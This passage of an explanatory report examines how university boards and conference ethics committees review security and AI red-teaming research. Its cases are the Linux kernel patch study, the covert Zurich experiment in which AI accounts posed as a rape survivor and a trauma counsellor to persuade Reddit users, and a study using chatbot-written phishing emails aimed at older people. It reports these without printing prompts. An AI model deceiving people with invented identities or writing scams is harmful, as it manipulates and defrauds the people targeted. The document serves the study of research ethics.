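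In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout for the patches. The programme committee thought a simulated software project would have produced evidence at least as good, with much less potential for harm. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu suggested getting community leaders' approval beforehand, much as a company's managers might authorize a fake phishing email without warning the staff. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now go further and require researchers to fully inform each developer they experiment on and get their explicit agreement, which seems to rule out any covert test.

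It is harder to tell how much the board's lack of technical knowledge mattered. The programme committee examined the board's documents in 2021 and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment. Experts reading the same form might also have missed the problem, although a kernel developer would probably have asked what would happen if a maintainer approved a flawed patch and the researchers' warning arrived late.

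Other evidence suggests that the weakness is common. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite several studies in which boards lacked the expertise to review security research or could decline to consider questions about disclosing flaws because no human subjects were involved. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 article in which Macnish and van der Ham criticized boards' technical knowledge based on two cases. One was Encore, a study of internet censorship that raised fears for users under repressive governments. This literature relies heavily on cases that went wrong, so it can't establish how often boards make such mistakes. Reidsma and colleagues have since written a set of questions that boards could adopt for reviewing how researchers disclose flaws.

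The conference made the most avoidable mistake. Its reviewers had the full paper and the technical knowledge to understand it, and one of them had noticed a problem. When outsiders complained, the chairs asked a university board about the study's ethics, although the board could answer only a legal question. The board decided only that the study was outside its remit, but the chairs thought it had dealt with the ethics and kept the paper on that basis.

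After the ban, the programme committee investigated properly, with more than 170 recorded exchanges among its members. It concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected and had not balanced risks against benefits as *The Menlo Report* requires. It also found that the paper's description of the patches was ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and that the experiments did not support its main claims. The committee could have found all of this before accepting the paper. The conference then set up an ethics committee that could reject papers regardless of technical merit, even if a university board had approved the research.

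The maintainers did more than either body to end the affair, but their intervention had drawbacks. The ban covered everyone at the university, including people who had nothing to do with the study, and it followed patches that were bad but not malicious. Kees Cook, a member of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, conceded in a May 2021 message that one notice should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. People who have just learned that they were deceived are badly placed to judge the deceiver fairly, and so is a company whose chatbot has been attacked.

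### Why a board may decline a jailbreak study

Most jailbreak research fits the legal definition even less well than the Linux study did. Researchers send prompts to a model and record its output. A model is not a living individual, and its output usually contains no private information about one. Paying people to rate the output does not necessarily bring the study under the rule, because the ratings are about the model. A board would have a clearer reason to act if the researchers tried to extract real people's private data from a model, or tested the model on members of the public.

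A board can therefore apply the law correctly and decline to review a paper that contains working instructions for misusing a popular chatbot.

Even when a jailbreak study involves human subjects, the Common Rule limits which risks a board should consider. Under its approval criteria, a board should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as research risks. The rule's example is an effect on public policy, so a board could argue that this exclusion doesn't cover a jailbreak that anyone can use the day after publication. A cautious board would probably not make that argument. It might check that ten raters had consented to read violent material, approve the study, and never ask whether the researchers meant to publish their prompts.

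The Linux case also suggests how others may misread a board's decision. An author can truthfully write that the university's board determined the work was not human-subjects research, and a hurried conference reviewer may conclude that somebody has checked the ethics. When a jailbreak paper includes this statement, usually nobody at the university has considered the danger of publishing it.

### What boards do well

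Despite these limits, boards have advantages that a conference or an attacked company lacks. Their members do not share in the credit for a paper, and at least one comes from outside the university. But boards are less independent of the university itself. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer, argued in the comments on LWN that Minnesota almost had to deny that the Linux study involved human subjects, because a federal grant had paid for it and the university might otherwise have had to return the money. He was speculating about motives, but a board that reviews a study after a scandal may well be judging its own employer's liability. If the board reviews the study beforehand, the university has much less to lose from a refusal.

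Boards also keep records. The programme committee could tell that Minnesota's board had received too little information only because the authors' account of the experiment was still on file. A researcher who decides alone that a jailbreak is safe to publish may leave no record of the reasoning.

The most important advantage of university boards is their power to stop a study. Federally supported research that needs approval may not begin until the university has certified that a board approved it. A board can also suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Minnesota's computer science department suspended the Linux research eight months after the researchers had sent the patches. Before they sent any, a board with jurisdiction could have required them to use a simulated project.

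Boards could use this power on some AI red-teaming without a change in the law. The Common Rule lets the head of a federal agency extend the rule's requirements to research the agency supports that would not otherwise be covered, so a funder could require board review of the jailbreak studies it pays for. Universities can also widen their boards' remit themselves. Either step would bring boards many studies they are not equipped to judge, so they would need voting members who understand AI systems, and they would need a form on which researchers must state what they intend to publish.

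## University boards and AI tests on people: Reddit persuasion and phishing emails

Attacking a model rarely counts as human-subjects research, but testing how its output affects people usually does. Two studies that became public in 2025 tested harmful uses of AI on people, and an ethics board reviewed each. In one, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of the discussion site Reddit who did not know they were debating a machine. In the other, the news agency Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent older volunteers scam emails written by chatbots.

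### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds an argument convincing awards its author a mark called a delta. The Zurich team wanted to know how often AI could earn one. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts replied to posts with AI-written comments and did not disclose this, which broke the forum's rules.

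The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the model was given only the post. For personalized replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The team says one of its members checked every comment for harmful content.

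| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Profiling the users was the most intrusive part of the design, and it raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

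The comparison with human commenters is also weaker than it looks. The team excluded 583 of its 1,061 sampled posts because they had since disappeared from the forum. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in total, a rate of about 8%. That is roughly three times the human rate, but only about half the rate the draft reports for its two best methods. The missing posts may explain the difference. A delta shows only that someone found an argument good at the time, and the team did not check later whether people's opinions had really changed.

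Many of the comments claimed invented identities or experiences. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience. The team had supposedly checked these comments for harm. The researchers' instructions to their profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

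### Advice that did not bind

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024, seven months before the experiment began. The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with Reddit's rules.

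The Zurich researchers did not tell the users or moderators about the study until they had finished collecting data, and they knowingly broke the rule against AI comments. They were free to do this because the ethics committee's recommendations were not legally binding. When a board's decision is binding, as it is for research on people funded by a US federal agency, researchers must meet its conditions or give up the study. The Zurich draft says that the ethics committee "approved" the study, but readers would not guess from that word that the committee had asked for changes it could not enforce.

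The experiment would probably not have happened if the committee's advice had been binding. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the moderators said they would have refused permission, so the researchers could not have posted their comments without breaking the platform's rules. Unlike Minnesota's board, Zurich's committee saw the study early. It identified the main problems without special knowledge of AI and lacked only the power to enforce its advice.

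Even that power might not have been enough, because the study changed after the review. Notebookcheck reports that, according to the moderators, the ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values, and the researchers then switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without approval. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling. Under US rules, researchers generally have to return to the board before changing an approved study.

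The lead researcher also changed employers. The university says that this person left in September 2024 and began the experiment afterwards, so the researchers are responsible (Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* gives the university's account). A binding decision from Zurich might therefore not have applied to the study unless a new employer or a funder had chosen to honour it. The university's position is awkward because it had also given the principal investigator a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but could not at first tell whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

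Reddit limited the experiment more than the committee did, though without knowing what it was. The researchers said they started with 34 accounts, and that within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, which hid their posts from other users. The experiment continued with the other 13.

### The moderators' complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and proposed to tell the forum's users about it. According to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), the hostile reaction surprised the researchers. The moderators asked them to apologize and not to publish, but they refused.

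The moderators also complained to the university, arguing that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on the forum without consent. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and had taken part in several studies (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The university replied that it had investigated and issued the warning, but that it did not have the power to block publication. It added that the project had produced important insights, that the risks, including trauma, "are minimal", and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate.

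A board that held this view of the risks could have waived consent even if its decisions had been binding. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, rejected that view, saying that manipulating people by deception was not low risk and citing the users' reactions as evidence of harm.

On 26 April the moderators told the whole forum about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that the company was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers agreed not to publish, and they later issued a full apology. The university said that the researchers had made the decision themselves, which may be formally correct, but they had refused when only the moderators were asking. The university also promised that its committee would review such studies more strictly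 and consult online communities before experiments began.

### Could informed people have taken part?

The researchers mainly argued that they could not have measured realistic persuasion any other way. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed and might therefore have behaved differently, as Linux maintainers might have if forewarned. Someone running a covert influence campaign would not warn the targets, so in the team's words, "an unaware setting was necessary". The researchers also said that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had chosen a place where people ask for arguments against their own views.

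Users of r/ChangeMyView have volunteered to have their minds changed and are used to saying when it happens. This makes them a poor stand-in for voters who come across propaganda, which weakens the study's claim to realism. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, thought the study's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and considered this a further ethical failing.

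Even if the study had been realistic, that alone would not have justified it. In a Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst describes what she would have checked before waiving consent. Like US boards, she would have required that the risk be low, that no other method be workable, and that participants receive an explanation afterwards. She would also have asked whether the knowledge was worth the intrusion, and would have let participants withdraw their data. Separately, she would have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school's administration before working there.

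Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being classed as low risk, but admitted she might not have foreseen that persona. Few reviewers would have foreseen it, because the team planned to have software write the comments and a board could not have read them in advance. A board could still have banned invented identities or asked to see a sample of the comments after the first week.

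The other critics disputed that the deception was necessary. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. Researchers can also tell participants that they are in a study but disguise its exact purpose until the end. The psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene describe this as a common approach in misinformation research.

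Two experiments from 2026 show how far consent can stretch. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to take part in text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute both approved the research. The AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

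The other experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), came closer to what the Zurich team had wanted. Participants agreed at the start to join a study in which they might see persuasive information, and AI then covertly tried to influence them for eight weeks. The researchers also built a system to alert themselves to unsafe exchanges so they could step in. The boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt.

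Its result gives the Zurich team some support. If covert persuasion does little over eight weeks while open conversations in other studies have large effects, laboratory results may be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. Tadepalli makes the same argument from the lack of visible AI persuasion in real politics. But the people in the eight-week study had consented. They may have been more wary than ordinary Reddit users, so part of the Zurich team's objection still holds. That part is much weaker than the claim that consent makes such research impossible, and too weak to justify profiling strangers and telling them invented stories about rape.

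### The phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Heiding had already found that university students were as likely to fall for phishing emails written by ChatGPT as for ones written by people, according to Carrier Management (2025). For the new test, Reuters reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and, according to MediaPost, picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone.

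In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested phishing emails on 108 unpaid volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. A Reuters journalist helped recruit them. The volunteers agreed to join "a behavioral study on emails", so they knew they were in a study but not that someone would try to trick them. Each received one to three emails within a few days. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page that explained this was research and asked some questions. The researchers took no money or banking details, and some of those who clicked later agreed to interviews. A human-subjects review board, which is not named in the paper, had approved the study.

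Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked. The researchers call them "compromised", a strong word for people who opened a link but gave no information. Emails by Meta's AI got 8 of the 12 clicks, from 91 messages. Grok's got 3 from 83 and Claude's got 1 from 22, while 40 emails by DeepSeek and 33 by ChatGPT got none. The figures show that an ordinary chatbot can write a scam that works on some older people, but there were too few clicks to show which chatbot writes the most dangerous emails.

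Heiding and Lermen concede that their volunteers may have been unusually careful, because they knew they were in a study of emails and received several within days. The Zurich team gave the same problem as its reason for not asking anyone for consent. It matters little in the phishing study, because people who suspect nothing would probably click more often than the 11% measured, and a low estimate is good enough for a warning about fraud.

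The paper describes debriefing only the people who clicked. It doesn't mention what the other 96 learned, and some of them may still believe that a real criminal wrote to them. Even so, all 108 had chosen to take part in research, unlike the r/ChangeMyView users.

### Who controlled publication

If an ordinary American board reviewed the phishing study, the researchers needed its approval before they could begin, and the paper reports no later changes to the design. But neither this board nor Zurich's committee decided what became public.

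Heiding and Lermen also tested how often six models would write scams aimed at older people. They named the models, gave success rates for each type of request and printed several of the requests. With one request, they included the complete email that a chatbot wrote in reply, which they had sent to volunteers. They said they planned to release all the code and data for that part of the work. Reuters published its own report in September 2025, two months before the paper.

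Publishing this much was probably reasonable. The requests were simple, so a competent scammer would learn little from them, while readers could see how weak the safeguards were. But the news agency and the researchers who made that judgement both had an interest in publishing. The board's approval covered the treatment of the 108 volunteers, not the danger to people whom a scammer might target with a published email.

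The paper in the Zurich case endangered hardly anyone. The moderators objected to its publication because it would reward the researchers for how they had obtained the results. Withdrawing the paper met that objection, but outsiders can no longer examine the full study and find out, for example, why the draft's success rates are so much higher than the overall totals imply.

The findings did not stay secret either. Retraction Watch had saved a copy of the draft and linked to it when the researchers closed access to theirs. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed published an analysis of them in 2026. They said their work was exempt from board review because the posts were public, were not written by humans and contained no identifying information.

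## Ethics committees at conferences: USENIX Security and NeurIPS

University boards rarely ask whether a finished paper is too dangerous to publish, but a conference can reject one for that reason. Its reviewers are specialists who read the whole paper, whereas a board usually reads a form about the study. Authors also have good reason to listen to reviewers, because computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences and need those publications to get jobs and promotions.

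USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences in computer security, invites papers on attacks, including jailbreaks. NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's chatbots. Both conferences appoint ethics reviewers, but they see only some of the papers and can only give advice.

### From a flag to a decision

In the 2000s, the programme committee of a security conference, the researchers who choose its papers, could still meet in one room and discuss every submission. Any ethical concerns came up in that meeting. Hantke and colleagues describe how a formal procedure replaced these conversations as the conferences grew. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013. In 2022, after the Linux study, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up ethics committees, and NDSS has since followed. CCS instead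 relies on its track chairs, who each oversee the papers in one specialty.

The ordinary reviewers judge a paper mainly on its technical merit, but flag it on the review form if they notice an ethical problem. One or two members of the ethics committee then read the paper, consider how its authors dealt with the problem and send them questions through the submission website. After the authors reply, the ethics committee makes a recommendation and the programme committee chairs decide. IEEE S&P announced after the Linux affair that its new committee could reject papers, but ethics chairs told Hantke and colleagues that such committees have no formal power to do so.

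Often the committee only wants to know something the authors left out, such as whether they told a company about a flaw. They can add the answer or, if they haven't told the company, tell it during the review. But they can't undo the mistreatment of participants in an experiment, and most of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed would reject a paper with that problem however impressive its results. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that publishing a paper about a serious problem lets many people look for a solution.

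USENIX Security gave authors less opportunity to fix their papers in 2026, when it abolished major revisions. The chairs could accept a paper, reject it, or accept it subject to changes that a committee member had to approve within two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to notify a company of a flaw but too short to redo an experiment. Papers from the second of the year's two submission cycles appeared on 12 August, the first day of the symposium, so a company notified on decision day, 14 May, had 90 days to act. First-cycle papers normally appear earlier, but their authors could ask the conference to hold them until the same date.

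Some conference chairs have also published a paper with a statement of their concerns on its first page. The networking conference SIGCOMM did this in 2015 with the Encore censorship study, by Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster. Participating websites ran code that made each visitor's browser try to load material from other sites, and the researchers recorded which attempts failed. Most visitors did not know this was happening, and some may have lived under governments that punish people who seem to be looking for banned pages. NDSS attached a similar statement to a 2021 paper about a way to track people through their browsers.

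Conference chairs disagree about these statements. Some told Hantke and colleagues that a statement explains the decision openly and warns others not to copy the work. Others thought it sets a bad precedent, because authors may conclude that a conference will forgive bad conduct if the results are interesting enough. Readers who find the paper on a public preprint server may never see the statement. A statement is a reasonable compromise for a study like Encore, where the objection was to how the researchers treated people. It would do very little for a jailbreak paper, because attackers can use the prompts regardless of any warning.

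### The USENIX rules for 2026

USENIX gave authors unusually detailed instructions for its 2026 conference. When registering a paper, they had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines, that they believed the research and their plans for it after publication were ethical, and that the paper had an ethics appendix of up to one page. Every author also had to confirm from their own account that the submission followed the conference's terms. The chairs could reject a paper without full review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or under the wrong heading.

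An attestation doesn't prove that the authors thought hard about ethics, but it weakens the common excuse that the question never occurred to them. Wu and Lu gave a similar excuse for the Linux study.

The appendix normally had to contain an analysis of stakeholders, including companies, society at large and the research team. For each stakeholder, authors described the possible harms and any rights violations from both the experiment and its publication. They also had to say what they had done to reduce each harm and which harms remained, and to give separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it. They could use another method if they justified it. A year earlier, USENIX had offered much the same advice but had not required anyone to follow it precisely.

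Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* for people facing this requirement for the first time. They separate direct stakeholders, such as participants and the people who run the system under study, from indirect ones, such as users, vulnerable groups and attackers who might misuse the results. One of their worked examples, which all come from their own papers, is a tool for finding flaws in the network software of small devices such as sensors. Attackers could exploit the flaws the paper described before anyone fixed them, and could also run the tool on other products to find new ones. A general method for producing jailbreaks raises both problems, so telling the makers of the models named in the paper would address only part of the danger.

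USENIX expected researchers to tell the responsible company as soon as they found a flaw. Researchers who had not done so before submitting the paper had to argue convincingly that the delay was better for the public, and the chairs could reject the paper if the arguments failed. The reasoning was that attackers might find the same flaw independently, so keeping quiet also exposes people to harm. For flaws that affect many organisations, USENIX suggested going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. That is sensible advice for jailbreaks that work on many chatbots, though a coordinator cannot provide a fix if none exists yet.

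Other instructions covered the conduct of the research. Authors who tested a live service without permission had to consider its costs and its other users, and explain why a smaller or safer experiment would not have been enough. They had to describe how they had protected their team from disturbing material, and show that its most junior members could make their own decisions about that material. If the authors had broken a company's terms of service, they should at least have weighed the risks first. In 2025 they had to justify the breach in the paper. In 2026 USENIX accepted that some might prefer to leave out the details, although this gives reviewers less to judge. Their reason is presumably that a written admission could help the company take action against them.

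Under the guidelines, authors also could not justify a procedure simply by citing an earlier paper that had used it, because the circumstances might differ or the community might have learned more since. USENIX explicitly called it unethical to foresee a harm, cause it anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. It also answered "No!" to the question of whether approval from a university IRB was a sufficient alternative to an ethics analysis, because it does not expect these boards to understand security research well. CCS told its 2026 authors that IRB approval was neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and referred them to the USENIX policy.

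USENIX also told researchers and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once it is complete. This is unusual advice from a conference, since conferences exist to publish research. Researchers who follow it never submit a paper, so neither the reviewers nor the public would know how often this happens.

Under these rules, the security firm from the earlier example, which found a jailbreak that worked on eight of ten chatbots, would have had to notify the eight makers before submitting, defend its 20,000 queries to live services, and explain how it had treated its raters and why it printed the prompts. The firm would still have written the analysis itself, as it would under *The Menlo Report*, but someone else would have read it and could have rejected the paper.

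### Dangerous code and the duty to share it

USENIX Security also wants researchers to publish their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials that readers need to check a result. In a jailbreak paper, these may include the prompts that worked. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* provides for rejecting papers immediately, even after conditional acceptance, if their authors do not share their artifacts publicly and permanently. There is a good case for strictness, given how many attack papers Lent and colleagues found without usable code, but the conference was also asking authors to limit the harm their work might do.

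USENIX dealt with this conflict by making exceptions. In 2026 authors could withhold artifacts if they explained why, and one acceptable reason was to keep attackers from using a method before defences were in place. This works well for an ordinary software flaw, which is eventually patched, so the authors can then release everything. But if no company can fully block a jailbreak, the authors could invoke the exception for years. A reviewer would have to decide whether a partial defence is good enough, and the rules gave no guidance on that.

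Another drawback of the 2026 rules was that they gave authors a reason not to show reviewers dangerous artifacts, such as a set of harmful prompts. If authors shared an artifact with reviewers, the conference would accept the paper only if that artifact stayed public, and a separate USENIX committee checked that it did. If authors withheld the artifact, reviewers would have had to judge its danger from the authors' description.

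USENIX's rules for 2027 largely solve the problem of reviewing material that should not be made public. Authors should now give reviewers all their artifacts if they can, and say which ones they will not make public. The rules accept "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding an artifact, and do not mention when defences might arrive. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see the material, and they must keep it confidential. A committee can therefore examine working prompts and still agree that the public should not have them, which neither a university board nor an ordinary reader of the paper could do.

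### Enforcement in 2025 and the retreat for 2027

USENIX Security 2025 was the first of the four leading security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper, and its chairs enforced the submission rules strictly. They rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) on administrative grounds, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second, according to their totals quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025).

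The chairs rejected these 350 papers for breaking submission policies of any kind, including the open-science policy introduced that year, so the total is not a count of unethical papers. Hantke and colleagues write that over 20% of first-cycle submissions were rejected this way, mainly because they had no ethics section. If they are counting the same 245 papers, the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions and the second had more than 1,160, so the rate of administrative rejection fell to about 9% or less within months. Authors had evidently learned to include the section, but the drop doesn't show whether they had also begun to think differently about their research. Neither figure includes papers that an ethics committee examined and found unacceptable.

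One former chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the rule, chiefly because of these rejections. But a serious argument for it is that authors who don't realize that ethics applies to them will not write an ethics section voluntarily, and another interviewee observed that the papers with the worst ethical problems tend to come from them. More than half of the interviewees said that writing a section had helped them reflect on their work.

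For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject papers on ethical grounds or ask authors for more information. It expects papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, so that everyone can concentrate on research with new or substantial risks.

This is a sensible use of limited time, but it could let some AI red-teaming through too easily. Jailbreaking is now an established research method, so an author could fairly describe a new jailbreak study as routine even if its prompts were more dangerous than any before them. The 2026 guidelines warned against relying on precedent for much the same reason, and USENIX still recommends them, though only as a resource.

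Hantke and colleagues would have kept the requirement with clear exceptions. They suggest that authors answer a few standard questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, then certify whether their paper needs a fuller discussion. This could take minutes for a harmless proof, and while a jailbreak researcher could also claim an exemption, they would at least have to answer the questions first.

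### Criticism from the people who run the committees

Hantke and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how these committees work. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences, the earliest from 1998, along with 12 messages from USENIX chairs and 37 review forms. They also searched the conferences' papers for ethics-related words and found them in 22.3% of the papers published in 2024. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read that year's papers and counted 27%.

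The most useful part of the study is a set of 20 interviews, which averaged 71 minutes. Ten interviewees were senior researchers, nearly all of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten were junior authors. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to talk, and 20 interviews can't show how common an opinion is. The interviews are better evidence of how the procedure works, since several interviewees had designed or run it.

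The interviewees' most basic criticism was that the committee acts only after the experiment is over. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee while they were still planning their work. At least four senior researchers thought this impossible with the people available. Two senior members recalled that authors could once ask for such advice, but few did, and the service closed. One explanation was that the authors who most needed advice had not thought enough about ethics to ask for it.

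A second weakness is that the committee sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. Reviewers who concentrate on technical questions can miss an ethical one, or mention it but not pursue it, as happened with the Linux paper. One interviewee suggested that the committee also examine a random sample of unflagged papers, an idea Hantke and colleagues support. Besides catching a few bad papers, the sample would give the chairs their first estimate of how many they usually miss. If the committee found serious problems in 5 of 100 sampled papers, for example, the chairs could estimate that about 5% of all unflagged papers have them.

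Some of the ethics statements were also of little value. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher expected strict enforcement to work like complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. Another thought poor statements were a temporary problem that reviewers could correct in their comments.

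The conferences don't always agree with each other. One interviewee had seen a paper that one of the four rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. The authors might have fixed the problem in between, so this case doesn't prove that the standards differ. But half of the interviewees complained that individual conferences change their own guidelines every year, and the requirement that USENIX introduced in 2025 and dropped for 2027 is an example. An author whose paper is rejected at one conference has good reason to submit it to another.

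Two interviewees dismissed the worry that rejected authors will publish elsewhere, because a paper in a minor venue has little impact and hardly helps a career. That is a good answer if the aim is to discourage bad conduct, but a poor one if the paper contains a working jailbreak, because attackers can use it regardless of the venue's prestige.

Hantke and colleagues asked the interviewees to rate seven possible reforms on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that conferences should adopt the reform.

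| Proposed reform | Average rating | An objection from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching material for particular research methods | 4.60 | Many authors would only skim it |
| Outside ethics experts on the committees | 4.60 | They may not know the technical field |
| Mentoring for new committee members | 4.25 | Mentors might pass on their own biases |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 | Those who don't care would rush through it |
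| One committee for all four conferences | 4.00 | The conferences have separate managements and budgets |
| Published summaries of ethics discussions | 3.90 | They could expose sensitive details, such as minor lawbreaking |
| A badge for thorough ethical reasoning | 2.45 | Nobody could agree on the criteria |

The researchers had told interviewees to ignore feasibility, which partly explains the high scores. The ideas for review forms were more practical. Interviewees much preferred written comments about ethical concerns (4.55 for comments to the committee, 4.35 for comments to authors) to a numerical ethics score (2.55). They also wanted the ethics questions on the form to be compulsory (4.30), as long as reviewers could answer that they had no concerns.

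The reforms they liked best would improve the committees' expertise, which needs attention. Only five of the ten senior interviewees reported any training in ethics, and chairs have tended to recruit people they happen to know have dealt with ethics in papers before. USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired each with a technical member, which two interviewees said had worked well. But a better-trained committee would still see papers only after the experiment, and only when a reviewer flagged them. Hantke and colleagues propose a body shared by all the conferences that could advise on difficult studies at the design stage. They have started a public wiki of ethics policies as a first step towards common standards.

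Junior researchers in particular said they knew little about how the committees reach decisions. The USENIX chairs offered some explanation in a transparency report published between the two 2026 cycles. Hantke and colleagues also favour publishing anonymized accounts of papers rejected on ethical grounds. These would be especially helpful in AI red-teaming, where authors deciding whether to print a prompt have few past decisions to consult.

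### Independence from the company under attack

Conference reviewers are more independent of a paper's authors than an employer or university is. USENIX hides the authors' names and excludes reviewers who are their colleagues, recent collaborators, former advisers, funders or close friends. This published list is about relationships with authors, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who works for the company whose product the paper attacks, though the chairs could presumably excuse that person from reviewing it.

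A reviewer from an AI company might look harder for faults in a paper that embarrasses the company, or want more of it withheld. But that reviewer may also be one of the few who can tell whether the attack would still work. Kohno and colleagues imagine a reviewer who learns of a flaw in their employer's software. Under the USENIX rules, the reviewer would have to keep the flaw secret, because reviewers may read submissions only to evaluate them. This dilemma is less likely if the authors notify the company before submitting, because the company then already knows about the flaw.

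### Advice at NeurIPS

NeurIPS receives far more papers than any security conference. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) gives two years of figures for the main track and a smaller track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems).

| Papers flagged for ethics review | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 362 of 10,411 (3.48%) | 395 of 12,345 (3.20%) |
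| Datasets and benchmarks | 112 of 447 (25.06%) | 107 of 976 (10.96%) |
| Total | 474 of 10,858 (4.37%) | 502 of 13,321 (3.77%) |

The organisers took the falling rate of flags as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, especially about datasets, where the number of flags barely changed while submissions more than doubled. But the rate would also fall if reviewers became busier or less inclined to raise concerns, and nobody checked the other 96% of papers to see whether this had happened.

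The figures don't show how many of the flagged papers were about attacking AI. In 2023 reviewers flagged 91 main-track papers for privacy and security and 76 for inappropriate applications or impact, and a jailbreak paper could fit either category. The 91 papers were 23% of those flagged in the main track, though NeurIPS reported 25%, apparently because it divided by the previous year's total. Both categories had grown since 2022, when they had 63 and 47 papers, partly because the form changed. Reviewers in 2022 could flag a paper without giving a reason, and did so for 80 papers, but in 2023 they had to choose at least one area.

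The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS are volunteers, and there were 396 of them in 2023. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS invited anyone able and willing to volunteer through an online form. Each reviewer would review up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July, with a second period until 13 August for urgent cases. The first week of the main period coincided with ICML, another large machine-learning conference that many of the same people attend. The two chairs who organised the ethics review worked for Microsoft and Intel.

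NeurIPS ethics reviewers, like those at the security conferences, only advise. They describe a paper's risks to the programme committee and suggest changes the authors could make. NeurIPS states that the programme committee alone decides whether to accept a paper and that the ethics review is not a punishment. In rare cases the committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics. When it has done so, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

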